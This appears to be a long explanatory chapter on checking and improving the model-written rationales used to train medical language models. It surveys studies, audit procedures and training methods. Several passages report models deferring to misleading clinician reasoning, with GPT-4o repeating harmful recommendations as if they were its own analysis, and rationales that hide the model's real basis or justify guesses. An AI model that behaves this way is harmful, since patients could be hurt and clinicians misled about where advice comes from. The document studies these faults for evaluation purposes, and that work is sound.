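Medical models also read explanations by people. In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral, Llama 2 and the medical model Meditron a physician's answer to a research question, with plausible explanations that could be correct or incorrect. The models then answered the question themselves. When the physician was right 38% of the time, Mistral could reach 74% accuracy, depending on the prompt. Llama 2 and Meditron were more sensitive to the prompt's wording.

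If the 74% comes from yes-or-no questions, which were among the tasks, it is less impressive than it looks, because a model that contradicted this physician every time would score 62%. The result still shows that a model doesn't have to defer to a wrong explanation, although all three models are now old.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 21 versions of eight newer models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps by itself. It then saw the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The clinician's list included the correct diagnosis in one condition, while in the other the clinician left it out and recommended steps that could harm the patient.

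Good reasoning from the clinician made the models 20.4 points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis, and misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely. Some of the gain must come from copying, since the clinician's text contained the answer. The losses ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, so Qwen's weakness in Ni's experiment could also have come partly from having little room to reason.

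GPT-4o also picked up the harmful recommendations. After reading the misleading version, it included 34 percentage points more of the clinician's harmful steps than it had proposed by itself. For Gemini 3 Pro, the increase was at most half a percentage point. A clinician could easily mistake a repeated harmful step for independent confirmation, because the model presented it as its own analysis.

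When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were told that the clinician was uncertain, they regained the accuracy they had lost and still benefited from good advice. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This vote cut the average share of potentially fatal steps, as rated by medical experts, that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It could not remove the rest because a model repeated those steps in most of its runs.

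## How can errors that the scores hide be found?

Doctors, crowdworkers and language models all accept some convincing wrong explanations, so developers have to test for errors, and different tests find different faults. Changing the options of an exam question can reveal that a model depends on clues in those options. Checking a rationale claim by claim can find false statements. Changing a finding in the question, or removing a sentence from the rationale, can show whether the answer depends on that finding or sentence.

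### Clues in the answer options

In an experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues removed the most useful clue, the correct answer, from 100 MedQA questions and replaced it with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then checked that this was the only correct choice, which left 68 questions. All six models lost accuracy. The Decoder describes the experiment in *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The last column converts each loss into a number of questions.

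| Model | Loss (points) | Net loss (questions, of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2 | 26 |

If iron deficiency were not among the options in the anaemia question, a model would have to reject thalassaemia trait, chronic disease and sideroblastic anaemia. It could do so if it had learned that none of the three lowers ferritin by itself. A model that had only learned to associate low ferritin with the words "iron deficiency" would have no option to match. A large drop in accuracy therefore casts doubt on the reasons a rationale gives for ruling out the other options.

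Some of the loss may have a more innocent explanation. "None of the above" is seldom the right answer on an exam, so a model may have learned to avoid it. The test also can't detect a false claim that leads toward the right answer. For example, a student that believes thalassaemia trait never causes small red cells would reject that option and get closer to the correct answer.

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models each question in seven forms: the original, one with the correct option always in position D, one with no option labels, one with Roman numerals as labels, one asking for the three wrong options, one with "None of the provided options" in place of the correct option, and one with no options. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% over the seven forms but got only 58.0% of the questions right in all of them.

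That gap is less alarming than it looks, because a model can't be right in every form more often than it is in its worst form, and GPT-5-mini's worst was the "none" version, at 64.1%. Some of those questions may also be faulty, since Bedi's expert rejected 32 of 100 similar ones. Further training on medical text didn't reliably help. Two of the three small models trained this way were right in all seven forms less often than the general models they came from.

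Cocchieri and colleagues also gave three models the four answer options without the question. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA, the highest of the three. Scores exceeded 50% only on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, where GPT-5-mini reached 51.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.1%.

This matters for answer filtering. In the earlier example of a teacher that guessed on 40 of 100 questions, one in seven of the kept rationales explained a guess. If clues in the options let the teacher get 44% of those 40 right instead of 25%, nearly one in four would. Each rationale for a guess could still discuss the patient's symptoms at length.

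### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

MedQA has been public since 2020, so a model might recognize the options from its training data instead of using clues in them. An exam on invented medicine removes that possibility. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exam. A physician made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and used it to write exam questions in English and French, 488 in total.

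The models averaged 63.8% on the exam without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who also hadn't seen the textbooks each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would give. They said they had guessed because the questions depended on invented terms.

Griot and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V3 more closely. It scored 70.1% when it answered directly and 70.3% when it reasoned step by step, so writing out its reasoning barely raised its score. It still scored 46.5% with the question removed, which memorization can't explain because the exam was new.

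In its reasoning for one question, the model wrote that an imaginary scan was the most specific test for an imaginary disease because it let doctors see inflamed Glianorex tissue. This led to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, the model applied knowledge of real autoimmune diseases or discussed exam technique, noting that "highly specific answers" are often correct when the other choices are generic.

Language models wrote the textbooks and the questions, and may have left clues that other language models pick up more easily than physicians do. The physician's notes probably also followed familiar medical patterns, so some of the models' guesses could be reasonable inferences. Even so, nothing in medicine supports an explanation's claims about the Glianorex beyond what the question says, yet a developer who applied an answer filter to DeepSeek-V3's step-by-step answers would keep about 70% of them.

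Two models with extra medical training, one of them trained only on multiple-choice questions, did better on the English version of the exam than the general model they were based on. They can't have learned anything about the Glianorex, so at least part of the gain from that training must come from skill at choosing options or from general medical patterns. The improvement didn't carry over to French.

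### Checking claims against an expert's reasoning

None of these exams checks whether an explanation is true. Experts can check this, but slowly, and a language model working alone is a poor substitute. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judges a rationale better when given an expert-written one for comparison.

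They collected 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each as a list of steps, and a third settled disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then read a model's whole rationale and decided, for each expert step in turn, whether the rationale supported it. With S for the set of expert steps, the score is:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of steps in } S \text{ that the rationale supports}}{|S|}$$

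Medical experts also scored the rationales of 12 models by hand, counting the necessary steps and how many of them were present. The table compares the experts' scores with those from the two ways of using the judge. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| | Judge without expert steps | Judge with expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores, by model | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
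| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Average scores given to the 12 models | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.77 |

The experts' average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Without the expert steps, the judge gave every model a high score, and the scores barely differed. Automatic measures of similarity to the expert text did little better, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.45. This is another reason to distrust the similarity scores that Qiu and colleagues used for MMedBench.

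Even with the expert steps, the judge sometimes credited reasoning that was raised but later rejected in the rationale, and sometimes marked a step as missing when experts found its essential content there. On average, experts agreed with about 85% of the credit the judge gave, and the judge found about 84% of what the experts had credited. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Three small Llama models scored one set of rationales between 0.70 and 0.89, while larger models scored the same set at roughly 0.52 to 0.55.

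A bigger limitation is that the formula measures what a rationale includes but has no penalty for false additions. Suppose the expert steps for the anaemia question are that low ferritin means depleted iron stores, that chronic disease leaves ferritin normal or high, and that thalassaemia trait leaves it normal. The rationale from the first example supports two of the three, so it scores 0.67. Adding a sentence saying that ferritin is normal in thalassaemia trait would raise the score to 1, even if the false sentence about small red cells stayed in. The human experts counted steps in the same way, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that either would penalize the false sentence.

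Finding false additions requires checking every claim in the rationale. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, used GPT-5-mini to check the rationales of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5-mini flagged an average of 2.6 claims per MedQA question as contradicting known facts or the question. A physician reviewed a sample of 100 claims and found that GPT-5-mini's precision was 96%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many false claims GPT-5-mini missed.

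### Can a model recognize its own bad argument?

A developer could have the teacher check its own rationales. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this kind of self-checking with ten models and questions from five collections, only one of them medical. In the most relevant test, a model was asked to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that anything was wrong. In a separate request, the same model was shown the answer and explanation and asked whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

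The average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.58. Chance alone would produce agreement half the time, so this score corresponds to agreement in about 79% of cases. GPT-4o agreed every time, while GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance.

Incomplete explanations were harder to detect. When a model had to leave out a step that the conclusion needed, the average agreement was −0.08, which means agreement in about 46% of cases. An argument for thalassaemia trait that never mentions ferritin has this fault, so asking the teacher to look for errors probably wouldn't catch it.

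Disagreement can mean that the model wrote a good explanation by mistake, rather than that it checked the explanation badly. A high score can also mislead, because the expected reply was always "yes" and a model that said yes to everything would score 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. A better check would mix flawed rationales with sound ones and count false alarms along with misses.

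They also found that models which agreed with themselves more often tended to repeat more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This held when comparing models but not when comparing topics within one model, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It is still a good reason to choose a checker other than the teacher, since a model that gets a claim wrong when writing will probably get it wrong again when checking.

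### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

One way to test whether a rationale is faithful is to change the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. If a model chooses iron deficiency when it is option A but thalassaemia trait when iron deficiency is option D, then position affected the choice, and a rationale that mentions only blood tests leaves that out. Researchers can also add a misleading hint, such as a note saying that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B and explains the switch entirely in terms of red cells, its explanation isn't faithful.

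Other changes to the question should change the model's answer, and the researcher can compare their effect with what the rationales cite. In this invented example, a model answers each version of the anaemia question 20 times, because its answers vary somewhat even when the question stays the same.

| Version of the question | Answers of iron deficiency, of 20 | Original rationales that cite the changed detail, of 20 |
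|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | |
| Ferritin normal instead of low | 3 | 18 |
| Red cells normal-sized instead of small | 16 | 17 |
| Patient aged 70 instead of 34 | 9 | 0 |

The model correctly relies on ferritin and cites it. It also cites the small red cells, and although changing them has little effect on its answers, it may still have used them as a second clue. The problem is how the model uses age. Changing the age alters half of its answers, even though low ferritin still points to iron deficiency at 70, and none of the rationales mention age.

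A researcher can also change the rationale. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, did this to find the passages that support a model's answer. As before, ℓ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. For a chosen answer a and a prompt u that contains the question and the rationale, the model's margin over the next-best option is:

$$m(u) = \ell(a \mid u) - \max_{b \neq a}\, \ell(b \mid u)$$

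If removing a passage lowers the margin, the passage was supporting the answer. Suppose the margin for iron deficiency is 2.0 with the full rationale, 0.4 without the sentence on depleted iron stores, and 1.9 without the false sentence about thalassaemia trait. Then the false sentence adds almost no support for the answer.

### When compression changes the reasons

Kim and colleagues studied how compressing a model affects its rationales. They used a standard method of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and computing power. They compressed four medical and general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to four-bit precision.

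To test each rationale, they removed any direct mention of the chosen answer and gave the rationale back to the same model with the question and options. The model then had to recover its earlier choice. The table gives averages for the four models, in percent.

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Choice recovered before | Choice recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpQA | 31.80 | 36.80 | 90.40 | 56.54 |
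| MedExQA | 50.85 | 47.10 | 88.75 | 85.18 |
| ChallengeClinicalQA | 28.09 | 26.98 | 88.23 | 86.18 |

On MedExpQA, accuracy rose by five points while the rationales became much worse guides to the models' own answers. Compression also changed more than half of the models' answers. The original models got fewer than a third of these questions right, so some of the new answers could easily be correct by luck. On the other two datasets, the rationales' scores fell by only two to four points, so the evidence for a large drop comes from one dataset.

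One example shows how a model's reason can change when its answer doesn't. A patient with pancreatic cancer has nerve pain that morphine doesn't relieve. The original and compressed versions of a model both choose the right treatment, but only the compressed version says that the patient's slow-release morphine and laxative may have contributed to the pain.

A low score on the recovery test is more informative than a high one, because a bad rationale can also pass. The model sees the question again, so it may answer without using the rationale. A persuasive but false argument for thalassaemia trait would also pass easily, since anyone could tell which option it supports.

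Kim and colleagues prevented most of the damage by making the compression method protect the passages that supported the original model's answers. This brought recovery on MedExpQA back to 88.47%, with accuracy at 31.54%, close to the original. A developer who compresses a student should recheck its rationales afterwards.

### Errors in the exam itself

All of this assumes that the question can be answered and the answer key is right. Liu and colleagues checked this for MedQA by tracing questions back to the websites they came from. The answers from OpenAI's o1 model had differed from the key on 63 of the 1,273 test questions. Of these 63 questions, 14 lacked a figure needed to answer them, and 12 were ambiguous in ways the websites had since corrected. So 26 of the 63 apparent mistakes, or 41%, came from faults in the questions.

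In one MedQA question, the reader has to say what is wrong with a patient's heart from a picture of the patient's pressure-volume loop next to a normal one, but MedQA doesn't include the picture. In another, a baby has a heart murmur and the correct answer is a particular genetic deletion. The website later added that the baby had tetany, a type of muscle spasm that points to the deletion and away from alcohol exposure before birth.

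The 26 faulty questions are a minimum, because Liu and colleagues examined only the questions that o1 got wrong. It may have given the expected answer to other faulty questions by luck or from memory. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out the problem in any of the 26, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in only six.

These questions are especially dangerous when the teacher model sees the answer before writing its rationale. If it has the answer but not the picture, it can explain the answer only by inventing what the picture showed or by avoiding mention of it. Liu and colleagues didn't audit MedQA's 10,178 training questions, but if the same 2% were faulty, about 200 of them would be likely to lead to such rationales.

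### Auditing a sample before training

The following procedure is one way a developer can combine these methods to check a set of rationales before training on it.

1. *Check the questions.* Look for missing figures, outdated guidelines and keys that an expert would dispute. Remove the faulty questions, and report how many there were.
2. *Draw the sample at random* from the rationales that survived all filtering, since those are the ones the student will see. If the teacher had the key, ask it the same questions without the key and sample separately from those it gets wrong. These are the rationales most likely to rationalize.
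3. *Split each rationale into claims* that a reviewer can mark as true or false. "Thalassaemia trait never causes small red cells, which rules it out" contains two, a medical rule and a conclusion drawn from it. Fix the splitting rules in advance, because the size of the pieces affects the error rate, as the step-level audit of distilled students showed.
4. *Blind the reviewers* to which model wrote each rationale and whether the developer hopes to use it. Mix in some rationales by physicians and some with planted errors. The planted errors show how many mistakes the reviewers miss, and the physicians' rationales show how often they raise false alarms.
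5. *Have two physicians review each rationale independently*, with reference works to hand, and a third settle disagreements. Before reading the rationale, they should list the steps that a good answer needs, so that they notice omissions. They then mark each claim as true, false or uncertain, and note whether a false one could harm a patient.
6. *Report the results in full*: the share of false claims, the share of rationales with at least one, the omissions, the uncertain claims counted both ways, and how often the reviewers agreed.

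A language model can help by flagging suspicious claims, but the physicians must also review a random sample of the claims it didn't flag to find errors it missed.

### How many rationales are enough?

The answer depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If a sample of n rationales contains none with a false claim, the true share p could still be above zero. The highest value that is reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

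$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to a training set of 45,048 rationales, the size of MMedBench's. The last column gives the approximate 95% range for a different result, where a fifth of the sampled rationales contain a false claim.

| Rationales reviewed | Highest plausible share if none has an error | Flawed rationales that could remain | Range if 20% have an error |
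|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,620 | 9–31% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,330 | 12–28% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 450 | 15–25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 130 | 18–22% |

So even if a check of 100 rationales finds no errors, the training set could still contain more than a thousand flawed ones. The result is even less informative about single subjects. If 300 rationales are split equally among 21 subjects, each subject has about 14. Even if those 14 contain no errors, up to 19% of the subject's rationales could still contain a false claim.

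Counting claims instead of rationales makes the sample look larger than it is. A hundred rationales with seven claims each yield 700 claims, but one mistake a teacher model makes about a disease will often lead to several related errors in the same rationale. If the correlation between claims in the same rationale is 0.2, the 700 claims give about as much information as 318 independent claims (700 / (1 + 6 × 0.2)).

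Reviewers' own mistakes also affect the error rate they report. If they catch 80% of the planted errors and raise no false alarms, an observed rate of 20% suggests a true rate of about 25%.

Comparing two sets of rationales takes far more work. A developer would need about 900 rationales from each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share with a false claim. Zhou's experts needed about 3,700 minutes to assess a model's rationales for 500 questions, or roughly seven and a half minutes per rationale. At that pace, two physicians who each reviewed all 1,800 rationales would spend about 450 hours in total. Checking every claim against reference works would take longer.

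## Which changes to training make rationales more reliable?

Because expert review is slow, researchers have tried to improve rationales with little or no expert time. They choose the training examples more carefully, change how the teacher model writes rationales, or reward the student model for more than the right answer. They nearly always measure the effect on accuracy and usually score the rationales automatically, but they seldom ask an expert to read them.

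### Keeping the best of ten

An answer filter can't distinguish between rationales that end in the same answer. In the MedQA audit, the student's reasoning became less accurate even though its training rationales had passed such a filter.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, ranked the rationales instead. They trained student models to predict from a Reddit post whether its writer had major depressive disorder. For each depression post, a teacher model wrote ten rationales. GPT-4o scored each one from 1 to 10 on how well it identified symptoms in the post and linked them to the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The student models trained on the highest-scoring rationale for each post.

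The researchers tried 27 combinations of teacher, student and prompt, and selection raised accuracy in 26. For example, a Mistral student of GPT-4o improved from 86.57% to 91.02%. The exception was a Mistral student of GPT-3.5, which fell from 80.53% to 79.86%. Training on the lowest-scoring rationales often gave the worst accuracy.

The students' own rationales also improved. Two people with psychology degrees rated 30 rationales from each model on a scale from 0 to 3. For Mistral, selection raised the average score for reliability from 2.27 to 2.66 and the average for following diagnostic standards from 1.97 to 2.73. Reliability included being grounded in the facts of the post. However, the raters scored whole rationales and didn't mark each claim as true or false.

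Some of the accuracy gain may have come from better answers in the training data. Song and colleagues trained on the teacher's own verdicts rather than the true labels. A rationale for a verdict of no depression has few symptoms to link to the manual, so GPT-4o would probably score it low. Choosing the best of ten could therefore have removed wrong verdicts, much as an answer filter would.

GPT-4o's scores also correlated more strongly with the human ratings for following diagnostic standards (0.565) than with those for reliability (0.327). The correlation for reliability was about the same as that of BERTScore (0.328), an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. When GPT-4o scored the depression rationales against the criteria for *anxiety*, its scores still correlated at 0.413 with the ratings for diagnostic standards. Much of the score must therefore reflect something more general than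 the depression criteria, possibly how clinical the text sounds. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten rationales could then favour plausible rationales over factual ones.

### SCOTT: making the student follow its rationale

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, changes both how the teacher writes and what the student practises. It was motivated by irrelevant rationales. Wang, Wang and colleagues read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no new information and 37% didn't justify the answer. For example, when asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 just restated that it can't.

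Their remedy is contrastive decoding, which favours words that depend on the answer. At each point in the rationale, the program compares the probability of a possible next word w when the prompt contains the correct answer y with its probability when the prompt contains a wrong answer y′ or none:

$$G(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid x, y, r_{<t})}{P(w \mid x, y', r_{<t})}$$

The teacher writes the word w with the highest total of P(w | x, y, r<sub>&lt;t</sub>) and G(w), where r<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the rationale so far. Suppose the word "blood" has a probability of 0.30 whether the prompt names iron deficiency or thalassaemia trait. Its G is 0, so its total is 0.30. The word "stores" has a probability of 0.20 with iron deficiency and 0.05 with thalassaemia trait. Its G is 1.39 and its total is 1.59, so the teacher writes "stores".

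SCOTT strengthens the answer's influence on the teacher, whereas outline-first generation tries to weaken it. Strengthening it makes sense if the main fault of the rationales is vagueness. But if the answer is wrong, SCOTT should favour false claims even more strongly than ordinary prompting does.

The student then learns from two kinds of example. In the ordinary kind, it writes a rationale and the correct answer. In the altered kind, the teacher writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student must give the answer that the rationale supports. For example, one question is whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The ordinary rationale is that the wildcat doesn't prey on them, so the answer is no. The altered rationale is that it does, so the student must answer yes. A label marks each example as ordinary or altered. On altered examples, training scores only the student's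 answer, so the student learns to follow false rationales without being trained to write them.

To test whether the rationales reflected the students' choices, Wang and colleagues trained another model to guess each student's answer with and without its rationale. On CommonsenseQA, rationales from ordinary distillation improved the guesses by 10.6 points, and those from the full method improved them by 17.9. The students' accuracy was nearly the same (75.2% and 75.4%). On three other sets of questions, the full method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

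Another test replaced half the tokens in the students' rationales at random. A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it was mostly ignoring what it wrote. The student trained with the full method lost 61 points. Such a student is more likely to get the answer wrong when its rationale is false, which could help a developer because an error that changes the answer shows up in the score.

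But a student can follow a rationale and still be wrong about the facts. Annotators compared 100 rationales from each version of the teacher on yes-or-no questions and judged that 63% of those from contrastive decoding supported the answer, against 48% with ordinary decoding. They also judged whether the rationales were grammatical and added new information, but not whether they were true. One of the rationales they rated as better explains why a dozen pickles wouldn't ease high blood pressure. It gives the recommended daily intake of sodium as 2,400 mg and the amount in a dozen pickles as about 0.5 g. A dozen pickles usually contain several times that amount, and the false figure doesn't support the conclusion, since 0.5 g is about a fifth of the recommended intake.

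### Training on how the answer reacts

LIFT has a similar aim but needs no teacher. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use the model's own reasoning as raw material:

1. The model reasons through a question in steps and answers it.
2. A program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact on a related topic, which the model rewrites in the style of the original step.
3. The model continues from the altered step to a new ending.
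4. The program measures how much less probable the original answer has become.

With a for the original answer, r for the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ for the reasoning after a change to step i, the score is:

$$s_i = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r^{(i)})$$

A score of 0 means the change made no difference, and a score of 0.7 means it roughly halved the probability of the original answer. The researchers keep examples that score between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean the model ignored the change and higher scores usually mean it wrote gibberish. They then train the model on the text that follows the altered step, giving more weight to examples with higher scores.

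The table compares LIFT with label-only fine-tuning. All figures except the last column are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Label-only, answering directly | Label-only, reasoning first | LIFT, reasoning first | Average score, label-only → LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 8 | 50 | 41 | 1.16 → 1.71 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 72 | 77 | 84 | 0.07 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 17 | 90 | 87 | 0.58 → 1.33 |
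| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 40 | 87 | 91 | 0.09 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 33 | 90 | 90 | 0.59 → 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 57 | 87 | 86 | 0.03 → 0.58 |

After LIFT, the answers depended more on the written steps in every case, and faithfulness also rose on two other measures. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, a larger drop than their error margins allow for.

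Part of the method also works against its aim. To protect accuracy, the researchers add the correct answer to the end of many altered examples, even though the reasoning before it is wrong. Without this step, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%. Nobody checked whether the rationales were true, and a model that did rely on a false rule about thalassaemia trait would score well. The researchers acknowledge that their scores only approximate faithfulness and that their collection of replacement facts may not suit medicine.

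Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at how the steps depend on one another. Another language model first marks which earlier steps each step needs. The researchers then hide the steps it doesn't need and measure how far the student's predictions for that step move (D₁). They also measure the further effect of hiding the steps it does need (D₂). Adding up over all the steps and the answer gives:

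$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

If hiding the unneeded steps moves the predictions by 1 unit and hiding the needed ones moves them by 4 more, unfaithfulness is 20%. A separate inefficiency score measures the share of the total dependence that is on steps that never lead to the answer.

Two changes to training were tested, both starting from the student's own solutions, filtered to keep those with correct answers. One trains the student to predict each step partly from the steps it needs, with the others hidden. The other deletes the steps that don't lead to the answer. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B on MATH.

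| Training | Correct answers | Unfaithfulness | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.70 | 17.26 | 13.34 |
| Answer filtering only | 78.20 | 19.77 | 16.83 |
| With unneeded steps hidden | 78.50 | 19.66 | – |
| With off-path steps deleted | 78.20 | – | 10.00 |
| Both changes | 78.80 | 18.25 | 11.83 |

Answer filtering alone improved the answers but made the reasoning less faithful on this measure. Hiding the unneeded steps barely helped, since the drop of 0.11 is far smaller than the margin of error. Even with both changes, the student was no more faithful than before training. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement in faithfulness as modest. Deleting steps worked better and shortened the average solution from 641 tokens to 611.

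This procedure does not check the facts. Deletion might remove a false aside, but it would keep a false reason for rejecting thalassaemia trait, because that reason leads to the answer.

### A case for model-written rationales

The best evidence for model-written rationales comes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. For each caller, nurses write a note, recommend one of 12 actions (from care at home to going straight to an emergency department), and record a reason. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained small T5 models to produce the recommendation and the reason from the note.

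One method trains the student in two stages. In the first, the student learns only to write rationales. In the second, it learns both to make the recommendation and to explain a recommendation it is given. At first it is always given the correct recommendation, but it is gradually given its own more often, up to 90% of the time. Without this switch, the student would train only on explaining correct recommendations, but would also have to explain its own incorrect ones when it is used.

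The researchers compared three kinds of rationale. The first kind was written by nurses, often as terse checklists. For the second, a language model, Qwen3-8B, reworded the nurses' rationales as full sentences. For the third, a model received the note and the nurse's recommendation and explained the recommendation, a method called answer-visible generation. The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100. Macro F1 averages performance over the 12 recommendations, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The middle column shows an older method that trains on answers and rationales together, with no first stage.

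| Rationales | Older method | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 49.69 | 50.06 |
| Nurse-written | 48.01 | 50.76 |
| Nurse-written, reworded by a model | 47.48 | 51.14 |

Label-only fine-tuning scored 48.78. Hasan and colleagues conclude that model-written rationales can replace costly human ones. The right-hand column alone can't show this, because all three students in it used model-written rationales in the first stage. Their scores are also close, with the nurses' versions slightly ahead. The middle column is a cleaner comparison, and the model-written rationales did best there, perhaps because a full sentence about the patient teaches a small model more than a checklist does. However, rewording the checklists as sentences didn't help the older method.

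These results come from the smallest student and 12% of the data. Reason2Decide raised the mid-sized student's score from 57.10 to 59.92 on the full dataset, with model-written rationales throughout.

Whether the rationales were true is a separate matter. Hasan and colleagues measured how closely the students' rationales resembled the reference ones, and had Qwen3-8B rate them. The "correctness" rating measures only whether the rationale fits the student's recommendation. Another rating measures how much of the information in the rationale appears in the patient's note, which is closer to a factual check, though it is still a model's judgment.

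A sample case shows how a rationale can closely resemble a correct one and still be wrong. A baby had repeated episodes of gasping for air. Two student models, trained with different versions of the older method, disagreed about whether the baby had a fever, so at least one was wrong. Their phrases differ by a single word, so a measure of overlap would barely separate them, but a nurse would treat a baby with a fever differently from one without. The researchers acknowledge that nobody reviewed the rationales and that clinical use would require such a review.

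### Tying the rationale to a source

A teacher model is less likely to invent facts if it is given facts to work from. In *MedReason*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o facts from a knowledge graph, a database of items such as diseases and symptoms and the links between them. GPT-4o picked out the medical terms in a question and its correct answer, and a program found the shortest paths between them in the graph. One path runs from difficulty walking, through ataxia (poor coordination), to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. GPT-4o then chose the most relevant paths and used them to write a rationale for the correct answer.

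Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 45.8% on eight benchmarks before training and 51.2% after training on these rationales. When trained instead on an earlier set of medical rationales from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project, it averaged 49.9%, scoring higher on MedQA (70.2% against 68.4%) but lower on the harder Medbullets questions. The two sets also differ in size and the questions they cover, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

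Physicians from seven specialties assessed a sample of the rationales and preferred them to the earlier set. The automatic check on the other rationales was much weaker. GPT-4o answered each question from the rationale alone, and the researchers kept the rationale if the answer was correct. About 32,700 of 45,000 passed. Since GPT-4o had written each rationale to support the correct answer, this check mainly tests whether the rationale makes its conclusion clear, not whether its claims are true.

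A path in the graph doesn't guarantee a true sentence either. It might link ferritin to anaemia of chronic disease without recording whether ferritin rises or falls, so GPT-4o would have to supply the direction from memory.

Retrieved passages can state the direction, and a developer can make the reward depend on them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes training a model to search for evidence, summarize it as separate claims with citations, and then answer. The model's credit for a correct answer depends on whether the retrieved evidence supports its claims. A language model checks this during training, but not when the finished model is in use.

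Suppose a model retrieves a passage saying that thalassaemia trait makes red cells small, writes that the trait never does this, and still correctly answers iron deficiency. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this response, but a reward based on comparing claims with the retrieved text should be lower. This comparison doesn't detect whether the text is out of date or omits something important. The dermatology experiment with CORA showed that a citation can seem to support a wrong answer.

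### Rewarding each step

Another approach is to have a process reward model estimate whether each step of the reasoning is correct. A developer can use these estimates as rewards in training or to choose between finished rationales. Med-PRM, which Yun and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a medical example. At the end of each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the step passes at 0.5 or above. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, evaluates the released version of Med-PRM.

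Verification by Med-PRM could catch the false sentence about thalassaemia trait in an otherwise sound rationale. But Med-PRM is itself a model, so if it had learned the same false rule as the teacher, it would accept the sentence, and training would then reward the student for repeating it. *MedAgent-R1* also criticizes Med-PRM and similar methods for not rewarding faithfulness to retrieved evidence.

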